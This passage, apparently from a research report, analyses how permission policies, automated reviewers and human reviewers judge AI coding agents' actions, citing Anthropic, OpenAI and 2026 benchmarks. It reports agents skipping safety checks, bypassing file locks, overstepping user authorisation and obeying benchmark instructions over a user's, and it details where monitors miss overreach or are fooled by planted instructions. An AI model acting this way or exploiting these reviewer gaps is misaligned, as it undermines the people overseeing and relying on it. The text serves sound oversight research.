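The next case is deleting a folder that the agent can rebuild, such as one of compiled program files. A rule against irreversible loss does not cover this if the source code remains. On Anthropic's severity scale, a fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores 0 out of 10. But the flag has to show what is in the folder, because rebuilding it won't bring back any handwritten notes saved there. "Can be rebuilt" also has borderline cases, since a folder of research results might take three weeks of computing to recreate. A rule would leave less to judgement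 if it let the agent delete only folders that a build script recreates from files still present.

In the last case, which comes from Anthropic's incident log, a command to release software fails a preliminary safety check, and the agent retries with an option that skips the check. The company's policy blocks this because it could affect shared infrastructure. The automated reviewer doesn't read tool output, so it has no record that the first attempt failed, but the option to skip the check is written in the command, which is enough to identify the violation. If the user said only "get this released today", that is too general to count as permission. The retry is a clear violation even if the check was faulty and skipping it would have done no harm. The user can give permission by telling the agent to skip that particular check.

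### Anthropic's written policy

The policy behind these verdicts is useful to study because it is public and detailed. Anthropic ships more than twenty block rules in four groups, which cover destroying data or sending it out, weakening security (for instance by switching off logs), relying on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The policy also has exceptions for cases like Fuller's truck, where a block rule technically matches but the act is harmless. One exception allows the agent to install software packages that the project already lists.

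Anthropic's configuration reference sets out which instruction wins when several apply.

| Type of instruction | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute prohibition | Sending data outside the trusted environment | Blocks the action whatever the user says |
| Ordinary block | Overwriting a branch's history with a "force-push" | Blocks the action unless an exception or an explicit request applies |
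| Exception | Installing a listed package | Cancels a matching ordinary block |
| Explicit request | "Force-push this branch" | Cancels the remaining ordinary blocks for that exact action |

A request counts as explicit only if it directly and specifically describes the action, so "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push. This rule answers many questions about permission in advance, but it is not always clear whether a request is specific enough. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether "overwrite whatever is on the server" describes a force-push.

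Much of the policy's clarity comes from its definitions. For example, the rule against sending data outside depends on what counts as inside. By default, only the working folder and the servers already linked to its repository count. Operators can add their own storage, websites and services without changing the prohibition itself. Anthropic advises them to start with their code-hosting accounts and main internal services, because that resolves the most common false alarms.

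A reviewer also needs the current version of the policy. Anthropic's engineering post listed pushing directly to the main branch as a blocked action. The configuration reference now allows a push to any branch of the working repository, unless the branch's name marks it as being for releases or published material. Two reviewers with different versions could judge the same push differently, and each would think the verdict was obvious.

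A developer can also add exceptions in local settings that override a company's ordinary blocks, so an action forbidden on one machine may be acceptable on another. To prevent this, the company has to use an absolute prohibition or a permission rule that the software enforces.

### A rule as text and a rule in software

Programmers often put rules for an agent in a text file inside the project. The agent reads the file, but nothing forces it to comply. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, such instructions affect what the agent tries to do but not what the software allows. The software enforces separate permission rules regardless of what the model decides.

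*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared the two forms. Markdown is the plain-text format people usually use for these files. The study gave four coding agents small programming projects, with the agents' own permission prompts switched off. Each run used a 278-word rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or no file. Three of the agents also faced temptations, such as a destructive shortcut or a planted instruction to send an access token to another address. In some runs, a gate stood between the agent and a simulated service. The gate was a simple filter with a fixed list of forbidden requests and no AI model.

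Agents made forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs behind the gate (3 with no file and 2 with the rules file), and the gate blocked them all. In 45 comparable runs with the neutral file and no gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7, though the service refused them in 3 of those. The study cannot show whether the rules file reduced successful violations, because a mistake in Dhuri's script put every run with the rules file or no file behind the gate in the three tests that used a gate.

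The study shows how differently agents can read the same line. The file required an idempotency key for any operation that can be retried, with webhooks and payments as examples. This key lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. The file also told agents to implement exactly what the task asked. Three agents added no keys that the task hadn't mentioned. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, read the line strictly and required keys where the task hadn't mentioned them. Its score on tests it could not see fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

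Dhuri had not planned this conflict and considers Codex CLI's reading defensible, partly because the file also told agents to choose the strictest reading when in doubt. With twelve projects and one run of each, the result is weak evidence of how often the agent would do this again. But it is a good example of a rule whose author did not notice an ambiguity until a reader interpreted the rule differently.

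Written rules can still change an agent's behaviour. In all 5 runs without a rules file, one agent used an access token it had found. In 5 runs with the file, the token never reached the service, although the gate had to block one attempt. Dhuri also cites ContextCov, a tool that turns written rules into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with ContextCov and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

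Software applies a rule every time, but only to actions that literally match it. Anthropic gives the example of a rule that requires approval for any command beginning with "git push". A command that does the same thing but has an extra setting between the two words doesn't trigger the approval request. Dhuri's gate worked because the forbidden requests could be listed in advance, and automatic enforcement of any clear rule depends on the same condition.

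### Measuring clarity by agreement

If a policy is clear, two careful reviewers should reach the same verdict on the same flagged action. An operator can test this by having two people judge the same actions separately. For example, if each marks 20 of 100 actions as violations, but only 12 of those are the same, they disagree on 16 actions.

| | Reviewer B: violation | Reviewer B: acceptable | Total |
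|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: violation | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Reviewer A: acceptable | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 84 actions, which sounds good. But most actions are acceptable, so two people who marked 20 each at random would also agree often. They would both choose "violation" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and "acceptable" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, which makes 68% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

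κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. At least one reviewer saw a violation in 28 of the 100 actions, and the reviewers agreed on fewer than half of those 28. With so few actions, the estimate of κ is rough, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.28 to 0.72.

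Correcting for chance agreement is especially important when violations are rare. Two people who each approve 97% of requests at random will agree on about 94% of them, but their kappa will be 0.

A low kappa does not always mean that the policy is unclear. In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the human tester and the automated reviewer agreed on only 247 of 1,053 commands, a kappa of about 0.02. The commands were clearly dangerous, so inattention is a more likely explanation than vague rules. A high kappa can also mislead, since two reviewers who saw only the migration command would probably both approve it and miss the deleted tables.

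Operators should measure how often reviewers agree on flags they have had time to read, and ask for their reasons when they disagree. If the reviewers read the rule differently, the operator can reword it. If one of them guessed at a missing fact, the flag needs more evidence. If they disagreed about what the user had permitted, the policy has to state what counts as permission.

Several studies of agent actions don't report how often people agreed on the labels. Dhuri reports no kappa because no second rater was available. Anthropic reports no agreement figure for its test set of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. The labels in Turan's simulation of reviewer fatigue were the author's own judgement. Error rates from such sets depend partly on labels that another careful person might have disputed.

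Dhuri's records suggest, indirectly, that an agent's authorisation is harder to identify than its actions. A keyword search picked out 64 messages in which an agent seemed to state what it was authorised to do, and Dhuri rejected 27 of them on reading. Dhuri rejected only 3 of the 537 messages that seemed to state what the agent had done. The evidence is indirect because it compares a person's judgement with a keyword search, not with another person's judgement.

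### Harmless acts forbidden, harmful acts missed

Critics of precise rules say that they forbid harmless acts and miss harmful ones that nobody foresaw. The name test for production machines can make both mistakes. Kaplow answers part of this objection by separating how detailed a law is from when its content is set. A rule can be detailed enough to include exceptions for harmless cases, so it is unfair to compare a crude rule with a subtle standard. But detailed rules take time to write, and they still miss acts that their writers never imagined.

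A general standard can cover harmful actions that specific rules miss. Anthropic combines its block rules with an instruction to judge an action by its real effect, not by the wording of the command, so an agent cannot escape a rule just by reaching the same result in another way. For example, if an agent writes a harmful script to a file and then runs the file, the automated reviewer has to judge the script.

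This reply has a drawback, because an action that only a standard forbids is not a clear violation. No rule specifically prohibits it, so the reviewer has to work out what the standard requires. If the standard is broad enough to cast doubt on ordinary work, it produces many flags that are slow to review, and these delay the clear ones behind them.

An operator can keep the standard narrow, for instance by applying it only to actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people's data. Reviewers can record their reasons for each decision under the standard, and when the same question keeps coming up, the operator can turn those decisions into a rule. In the branch example, writing the rule would be worthwhile after about 60 flags, or sooner if the recorded reasons made it quicker to write.

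## Why ambiguous flags are misjudged

When a flag fails any of the three tests for a clear violation, the reviewer still has to allow or stop the action. Whether the reviewer can decide correctly depends on what is missing and who could supply it.

### Missing facts, uncertain authorisation and silent policy

| What is missing | What would settle the verdict | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | More evidence about the action and its effects | The reviewer, or software that gathers the evidence |
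| Authorisation | An answer about what the user permits | The user |
| Policy | A decision about what the rule should be | Whoever owns the policy |

All three gaps can affect the request to "clean up old branches." Suppose the company accepts implied permission, and the agent's pattern matches 14 branches on the shared server. The flag shows only the pattern, so the reviewer lists the branches. Eleven contain work already in the main project, and three contain work that exists nowhere else. Checking this takes a few minutes and settles the facts.

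The reviewer still doesn't know whether the user meant the branches on the server, and rereading a four-word request won't settle it. The reviewer asks, and the user confirms that they meant all 14.

One of the three unmerged branches belongs to a colleague who is on leave. If the policy doesn't cover whether one programmer may have another's unfinished work deleted, the user's answer doesn't settle the verdict, because the user may have no right to give that permission. Someone responsible for the policy, such as the head of the team, has to decide.

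More reading time helps only with missing facts. Let q be the probability that the user authorised the action, given everything the reviewer can read. A reviewer who has to guess, and always picks the likelier answer, is right with probability

max(q, 1 − q).

If 60% of users who make this request in these circumstances mean to include the server, even a perfect reviewer will be right only 60% of the time, whether they spend ten seconds or an hour.

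Extra reading time can settle whether an action was authorised only when someone has already decided the question. The user may have given permission in an earlier message that the reviewer skimmed, or there may be a rule that the reviewer hasn't found. In both cases the reviewer lacks a fact, and extra time helps only if someone recorded it.

The likelier answer is not always the better guess, because the two errors can have very different costs. Suppose a wrong approval costs 10 hours of rebuilding and a wrong refusal costs the user 15 minutes. With q at 60%, approving costs an average of 4 hours and refusing costs 9 minutes, although the refusal is wrong more often. If H is the cost of a wrong approval and D the cost of a wrong refusal, approving is the better guess only when

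q > H / (H + D),

which here is about 98%. Asking is better than either guess if it takes the user only a minute.

The user may not have an answer ready, though. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that checking an agent's work is difficult partly because users' criteria are subjective and change. A user who typed "clean up old branches" may not have thought about the server until the reviewer asked.

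### How Anthropic's automated reviewer misread consent

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on three sets of actions. The error rates, from March 2026, offer some evidence about which gap causes the most trouble.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
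| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In the 52 cases of overreach, an agent was trying to do the user's task but went beyond what the user had authorised. Reviewers missed these cases three times as often as the synthetic data leaks, even though many of the leaks were disguised. A reviewer can often recognise a leak from its destination, but must know what the user permitted to recognise overreach. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two sets also differ in other ways.

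The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. If that overreach is also harder to recognise, the true miss rate is higher.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer detected the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. In one example, it treated "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project) as consent to a force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned. In another, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one. If Anthropic examined only the nine or so misses in this test, "most" could be as few as five.

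Further reasoning about the same messages did not help. The second stage, which writes out its reasoning, can only release actions that the first stage has stopped, so it could not have lowered the miss rate. It released about one in ten of the stopped overreach cases, wrongly treating weak signs of consent as permission.

Anthropic also varied what the automated reviewer could read. The reviewer did worse on the overreach cases when it could also read the agent's own messages and the tool output. When Anthropic removed the user's messages and left only the tool calls, the miss rate was the lowest of all, because the reviewer had no user messages to misread as consent. But it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because it couldn't see their requests. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it tried did more harm than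 good.

Supplying missing facts has worked better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones an automated reviewer would miss. According to Anthropic, later changes to the reviewer mainly gave it more context, such as whether a repository is public and what state its files are in. The miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The changes also included new rules on handling data, so the added context may not explain the whole drop. The attacks were also deliberately malicious, so the result may not apply to a helpful agent that goes too far.

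### A test made of ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same product in April 2026 on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request had a clear aim but left open which objects it covered, how far the effects could spread, or how risky the work was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each verdict with an answer key. Of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation, 81.0% took effect (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

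Some of those misses were not errors of judgement. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode exempts from review. Ji and colleagues found that agents routinely achieved through file edits what they could also have done with a command. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, gives overall counts, and combining them with the paper's rates produces this breakdown:

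| | Beyond authorisation | Authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 64 | 47 |
| Automated reviewer never saw | 51 | 42 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

Of the 115 misses, 51 (44%) were edits that the automated reviewer did not see. The other 64 were misjudgements, which gives a miss rate of 70.3% for the actions it did see.

The reviewer blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones, so its decisions were almost unrelated to whether the user had given permission. A stricter threshold would probably have blocked more of both, so leniency alone does not explain the errors. With only 160 actions, the test may have missed some ability to tell the two apart, but a rough 95% interval puts the reviewer's advantage over chance at no more than about 12 percentage points.

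BestHub also reports that the reviewer reacted to apparent danger. The miss rate fell from 94.4% when an action could affect a single object to 77.6% when it could affect many. The false-alarm rate rose from 9.2% for low-risk actions to 34.8% for high-risk ones. This fits Anthropic's account of a reviewer that recognises danger better than it recognises permission.

The 81% and Anthropic's 17% are compatible because a miss rate depends on the mix of cases in the test. Anthropic's 52 cases came from actions that somebody had refused or flagged, so people had been able to recognise them as overreach. Ji and colleagues chose requests that left the limits unclear, and their miss rate included edits that the reviewer never saw. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of recognisable overreach and 70% of ambiguous overreach. Its miss rate would be 17% if about 12% of the cases were ambiguous, and 70% if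 all of them were.

The answer key is also open to question. According to BestHub, a Claude model labelled the actions and people checked the labels. Where a request was ambiguous, another careful reader might have judged a "miss" to be authorised.

Neither rate describes the current product. By August 2026, the automated reviewer could see whether a repository had unsaved changes before a command ran that might discard them. Anthropic's August announcement gives no new miss rate for real overreach. The gap in coverage remains because the documentation still exempts most edits inside the project folder.

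### How benchmarks define overreach

Users seldom list everything an agent may do, so anyone building a benchmark of overreach has to set the limits. Several 2026 benchmarks include such limits for harmless tasks, in which nobody is attacking the agent and it can fail only by doing too much.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 scenarios for *Overeager Coding Agents*, each with a fixed list of forbidden outcomes. In one, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production passwords. An agent that deletes the passwords has overreached, even though it completed the task.

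The researchers ran 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in a paragraph stating what the user consented to. Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 overreached in 13 scenarios without the paragraph and in none with it. Two other models showed similar increases when it was removed. The researchers had picked these 76 scenarios by hand, and in the full set, where the prompts also varied in other ways, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points. How much a statement of consent matters can therefore depend heavily on the situation.

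The software around the model mattered more. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code with permission checks off, and in 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. The two products differ in other ways too, but this is the result to expect if many of these cases needed an answer from the user.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off records of 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a model play the user for the next few turns. In one situation, the agent needed to change a file but found it locked. Three agents got round the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions.

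A lock may be a deliberate restriction or a faulty setting, and Lim and Neo recognise that the agents could have taken it for either. They therefore repeated the test with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With this rule in place, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra never bypassed the lock, and Kimi K3 did so in 13 sessions. The rule would also help a reviewer, because bypassing the lock would clearly violate it.

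*ScopeBench* (2026) uses a similar comparison, giving agents the same task with no statement of scope, a casual one or a formal one. Finishing the task requires actions that both statements forbid but that are permitted when there is no statement. An agent that finishes the task when a scope is stated must therefore have gone outside that scope.

Other benchmarks attach a contract to each task that specifies what the user has authorised. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) does this for 286 tasks, 168 of them with harmless triggers. The choice of contract can change the results. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), the overall rate of unauthorised side effects fell from 15.2% under the default contract to 7.6% when only changes visible to outsiders counted. Even under this looser contract, the rate was 27.3% on ambiguous tasks and 2.0% on tasks with other traps.

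Disputes over the limits also arose when Lim and Neo had a person check 30 of the model judge's verdicts. One situation tested whether an agent would make changes when the user had only asked questions. The person and the judge disagreed on three of the ten cases. In all three, the agent had edited only comments or documentation. The written definition covered any edit, but the person had assumed that trivial ones didn't count. In two cases with the locked file, the person couldn't tell what had happened because the record had too little evidence.

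Giving a reviewer the complete policy may not be enough either. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Adding the full policy to a model's instructions had little effect on its verdicts, and no automated judge beat a trivial baseline at recognising whether an agent had followed the policy. Human annotators also found this hard. Missing facts may explain part of the models' difficulty, since 57 of the 120 conversations were longer than the judge's input limit.

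### What is known about human reviewers

Nearly all these benchmarks measure whether a model oversteps its authorisation, not whether a person would notice. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers did measure whether people notice, but it used clearly dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how people handle ambiguous ones.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned task and 7 went beyond it. One group of 34 approved or refused each action.

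This group refused 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, spending an average of about 8 seconds on each. But their verdicts varied greatly from one action to another.

| Action beyond the assigned task | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% |
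| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% |

Most people may have approved the phone call because it seemed part of preparing for a flight. That would resemble the automated reviewer's mistake of stretching a request to cover related actions. But the call was also cheap and harmless, whereas a public post discloses information that nobody can fully take back. Yan did not vary ambiguity separately from cost, privacy and usefulness, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

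The participants were also playing the user. A user who approves a call they never asked for may be giving permission, which isn't a misjudgement. Yan therefore measured separately whether an action belonged to the task and whether the participant wanted the assistant to take such actions. A reviewer from a security team can't give that permission, because approving the action doesn't make the user want it.

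Another group of 35 wrote their own rules beforehand for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, leaving most of the policy undecided until an action came up. When the assistant asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 66.8%, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything. The comparison is uneven, because the assistant did not ask people who chose "never", and Yan added participants to this group without random assignment.

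The programmers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) judged the same permission acceptable or unacceptable depending on its scope, the task and the environment, which may help explain why general rules are hard to write. Some were more careful at work than on personal projects.

None of these studies tests people on the same action with different evidence of permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) has a suitable design, though it tests automated reviewers. Each scenario keeps the request, the policy and the effect fixed and changes only the evidence of permission, such as who granted it or whether it is still valid. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses gets half the versions wrong. Researchers could show the same scenarios to people and record how long they took and whether they asked the user when the evidence was insufficient.

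### Violations that no single action shows

An action can also be ambiguous because its meaning depends on what came before. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes sequences that violate the policy as a whole even though every step complies with it.

*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G mobile network. The agent gradually lowers the priority of the part reserved for public safety. Each change passes the local checks, but together they leave the network unable to recover within the required time. Nothing is hidden, and a reviewer who approved each change might have judged every flag correctly on the evidence it contained.

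A series of actions can still be a clear violation if a rule limits the total and the flag shows the total so far. Suppose a company allows three marketing messages per customer per week, and an agent prepares a fourth at the request of a different employee. The fourth message looks as acceptable as the first, but with a count beside it, the reviewer can see at once that it breaks the limit. Judging a series is harder when the rule is a general standard or when many different actions combine to produce the harm. The reviewer then has to work out what the series is leading to and whether the user would have agreed to that result.

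OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model that could work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the company saw cases in which each step could look acceptable but the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. In another incident, a user told the model to post its results only on Slack, an internal messaging service. But the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit results on GitHub, and the model published them there. A reviewer who knew only the benchmark's instructions could have mistaken the submission for part of the task.

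OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole series of actions as it develops. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and may let the work continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones low in severity. It gives no counts or false-alarm rate, and the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

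If the harm depends on the last step, pausing before that step is enough, but in the network example, some of the damage occurs before the series of steps looks wrong.

Judging a series also takes much longer than judging one action. If a reviewer needs 6 seconds to read each action and its result, a session of 200 actions takes 20 minutes. If the monitor raises a flag after every 50 actions and a different reviewer starts from the beginning each time, the four reviewers read a total of 500 actions, which takes 50 minutes. At the same speed, the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion would take more than 29 hours to read.

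Longer series also produce more false alarms. If a monitor checks each of n acceptable actions separately, with a false-alarm rate of p, the probability that it wrongly flags the series at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) uses this formula to explain false alarms in series that average about 15 actions. With p at 0.4%, the probability of a false alarm is about 6% for a series of 15 actions and 55% for one of 200. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a monitor that wrongly flags one action may wrongly flag similar ones. In the paper, the model checks each suspected violation again before it marks the series, and rejects any based on a rule that doesn't apply.

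A reviewer could decide faster if the flag picked out the few actions that matter and showed their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) studies this with 80 volunteers, who each decided on 12 requests from an agent. Two of its four interfaces contain the same facts, but one lists the agent's history by time and the other links past actions to their cumulative consequences, so comparing them separates the benefit of better organisation from that of more information. But such a display cannot supply the user's answer or a missing rule, and a reviewer who reads only the selected actions depends on the monitor to have chosen the right ones.

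The extra time spent reviewing ambiguous flags also delays the clear flags waiting behind them. In the earlier queue example, if each ambiguous flag took 25 minutes to review instead of 20, the average wait would rise from 18.6 minutes to about 53.

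## Which decisions to give to rules, automated reviewers and people

People can quickly and correctly judge an action that clearly breaks a stated rule, but software can often block such an action without them. Ambiguous flags need human judgement, and people settle them slowly. As a company automates more decisions, difficult flags make up a larger share of those its reviewers still receive.

One approach is to have a person review every consequential action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer much as a person would, recommends a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval for high-impact actions. It allows low-risk browsing to be logged and checked later.

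Another response is to let software decide most flagged actions and send people only the ambiguous ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both do a version of this in their coding agents. Microsoft's prerelease documentation for computer-using agents describes an agent that asks a designated person when it needs confirmation or more information. This spares the person routine requests, but an agent that confidently misreads its instructions is unlikely to ask.

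People can also decide before the work starts, by approving a plan or setting permissions. This way they don't have to keep up with the agent, but they have to decide without knowing what it will come across.

### When human review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a flag is real, meaning that the action is harmful. Let q be the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful action, and H the harm it would do. Let r be the chance that the reviewer wrongly stops a harmless action, B the loss from that, and w the cost of waiting for the decision. Compared with letting the action go ahead, a review is worth on average

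p·q·H − (1 − p)·r·B − w.

The three terms are the harm the reviewer prevents, the acceptable work the reviewer wrongly stops, and the delay.

Suppose 8% of flags are real, a harmful action costs $1,000, each wait for review costs $12, and the reviewer never stops a harmless action. A reviewer who stops 90% of harmful actions prevents $72 of harm per flag, for a net gain of $60 after the cost of the wait. A reviewer who stops 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, loses about $1 per flag. Under these assumptions, a reviewer has to stop at least 15% of harmful actions to cover the cost of the wait. All the inputs in this example are invented except the 13.6%.

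A company can't learn q by asking its reviewers how careful they are. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 70.1% of the software practitioners surveyed said they paid close attention to permissions. Anthropic tested different people, but the contrast with its 13.6% result is a reason to measure q with planted cases.

An extra flag causes more waiting when the reviewer is busier. In the earlier model with 2-minute reviews, one more flag an hour adds about 9 minutes to the agents' total waiting time if 15 flags already arrive each hour, and 300 minutes if 27 do. If reviewers tire as Turan assumes, w should also include the lower chance of catching the next harmful action. Turan adds that a monitor has to limit how much it sends to people, because an attacker could otherwise flood reviewers with requests.

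A company could instead block every flagged action automatically, which is worth p·H − (1 − p)·B per flag. If a wrong refusal costs $20, automatic blocking is worth $61.60 per flag, slightly more than the careful reviewer. If it costs $100, automatic blocking loses $12 per flag, and the careful reviewer is clearly better. For a clear violation of a sound rule, p is close to 1, so there are almost no wrong refusals to avoid and a reviewer adds only delay and a chance of error.

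A person who checks only the actions an automated reviewer has allowed will find fewer harmful ones. Suppose the automated reviewer stops 89% of harmful actions, as it did with the commands planted in Anthropic's experiment, and hardly any harmless ones. Only about 0.9% of the actions it allows are then harmful. If a harmful action could do $1,000 of damage, having a careful person check every allowed action costs about $3.50 more per action than it saves. If the possible damage is $100,000, the same check saves about $840 per action after its cost. Even a person who stops only 5% of these harmful actions, as the testers did with commands the automated reviewer had missed, would save about $37 per action after the cost of checking. A second, human check therefore makes most sense for the few actions that could do very great harm.

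### How Anthropic's automated reviewer works

The auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code combines fixed rules with the two-stage model check described earlier. Before these checks, separate software scans text from web pages, files and tools for planted instructions, and warns the agent if it finds any. The fixed rules then allow routine actions, and the model checks the rest. If both stages block an action, the software gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer way to do the task without working around the block. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. In the original version, a run with no user interface ended at this point.

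When a refusal comes with a reason, the agent usually needs only one more attempt to recover from a wrong one. If every wrong refusal ended the session, auto mode would be impractical for long tasks, because a session of 200 acceptable actions will more often than not contain at least one. Returning a reason therefore lowers B in the formula, which makes automatic blocking worthwhile for more kinds of action.

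But each new attempt is another chance to get something harmful through, so the software needs to stop an agent that keeps trying. The automated reviewer missed 17% of the overreach in Anthropic's test. If it missed each attempt independently at that rate, an agent that tried three variants of a forbidden action would get at least one through about 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). Such variants resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower.

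The limits of three refusals in a row and twenty in total detect different problems. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, three independent false alarms in a row would be extremely rare. Three refusals in a row therefore usually mean that the automated reviewer keeps blocking something specific the agent is trying to do, and a person may be able to settle whether to allow it. Twenty refusals in total can build up from false alarms alone after about 5,000 acceptable actions, so an agent that runs for days could stop and wait for its user without having done anything wrong.

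Agents that delegate work to other agents need extra checking. The second agent gets its instructions from the first, and the automated reviewer would treat them as authorised, as if the user had written them. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's request is still available for comparison. When the second agent finishes, the automated reviewer checks its actions and attaches a warning to the results if it finds a problem.

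### How OpenAI's Auto-review works

By default, OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can read files, edit files in a set folder and run local commands, but has no network access. Actions inside the sandbox run without approval. Codex has to request permission for anything else, and in Auto-review mode a separate agent decides on these requests instead of the user.

This automated reviewer considers what the user wants, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects. It can approve a risky action that the user has explicitly requested. If it refuses, Codex receives the reason and tries to continue. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. After repeated refusals, the software stops the run.

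They illustrate the process with 10,000 actions from internal use:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automated reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the automated reviewer | 713 |
| Refused by the automated reviewer | 7 |
| Codex continued in a safer way after a refusal | 4 |
| Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of 3. A person with only three questions has less reason to answer them carelessly, but the questions are likely to be difficult because the agent couldn't find an acceptable way to continue on its own. The counts also don't include how many of the 713 approved actions the automated reviewer should have refused.

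OpenAI's tests give some indication of that.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | Approved 99.1% |
| Synthetic cases of overreach | Refused 90.3% |
| Synthetic attacks through planted instructions: running remote code, stealing secrets, uploading data | Refused 99.3% |
| The same kind of attack, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | Refused 90.2% |
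| Records from a difficult monitoring benchmark | Refused at least one action in 96.1% |

The 99.1% measures agreement with users, who may have approved requests by reflex. The results for planted instructions depend heavily on which attacks count. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the automated reviewer let most of the additional cases through because it did not consider them serious enough, and that the researchers often agreed. That may be right, but it means the miss rate depends partly on how serious a case must be to count.

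They also warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In OpenAI's tests, people and automated attackers found ways to mislead the automated reviewer into approving commands. Auto-review also offers little protection against a model that hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do the damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews the action.

Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare the two products. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attacks ten times each, using planted instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attacker's instructions in about 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review. Automated review therefore prevented roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, far less than the 99.3% in OpenAI's own test, which used different attacks.

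No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, used their own browser connection instead of Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and tested a version of Auto-review that OpenAI has since replaced.

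### Why the comparison of real sessions is inconclusive

The evidence closest to everyday use is Anthropic's comparison of sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. The agent did unrequested harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap also appeared at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

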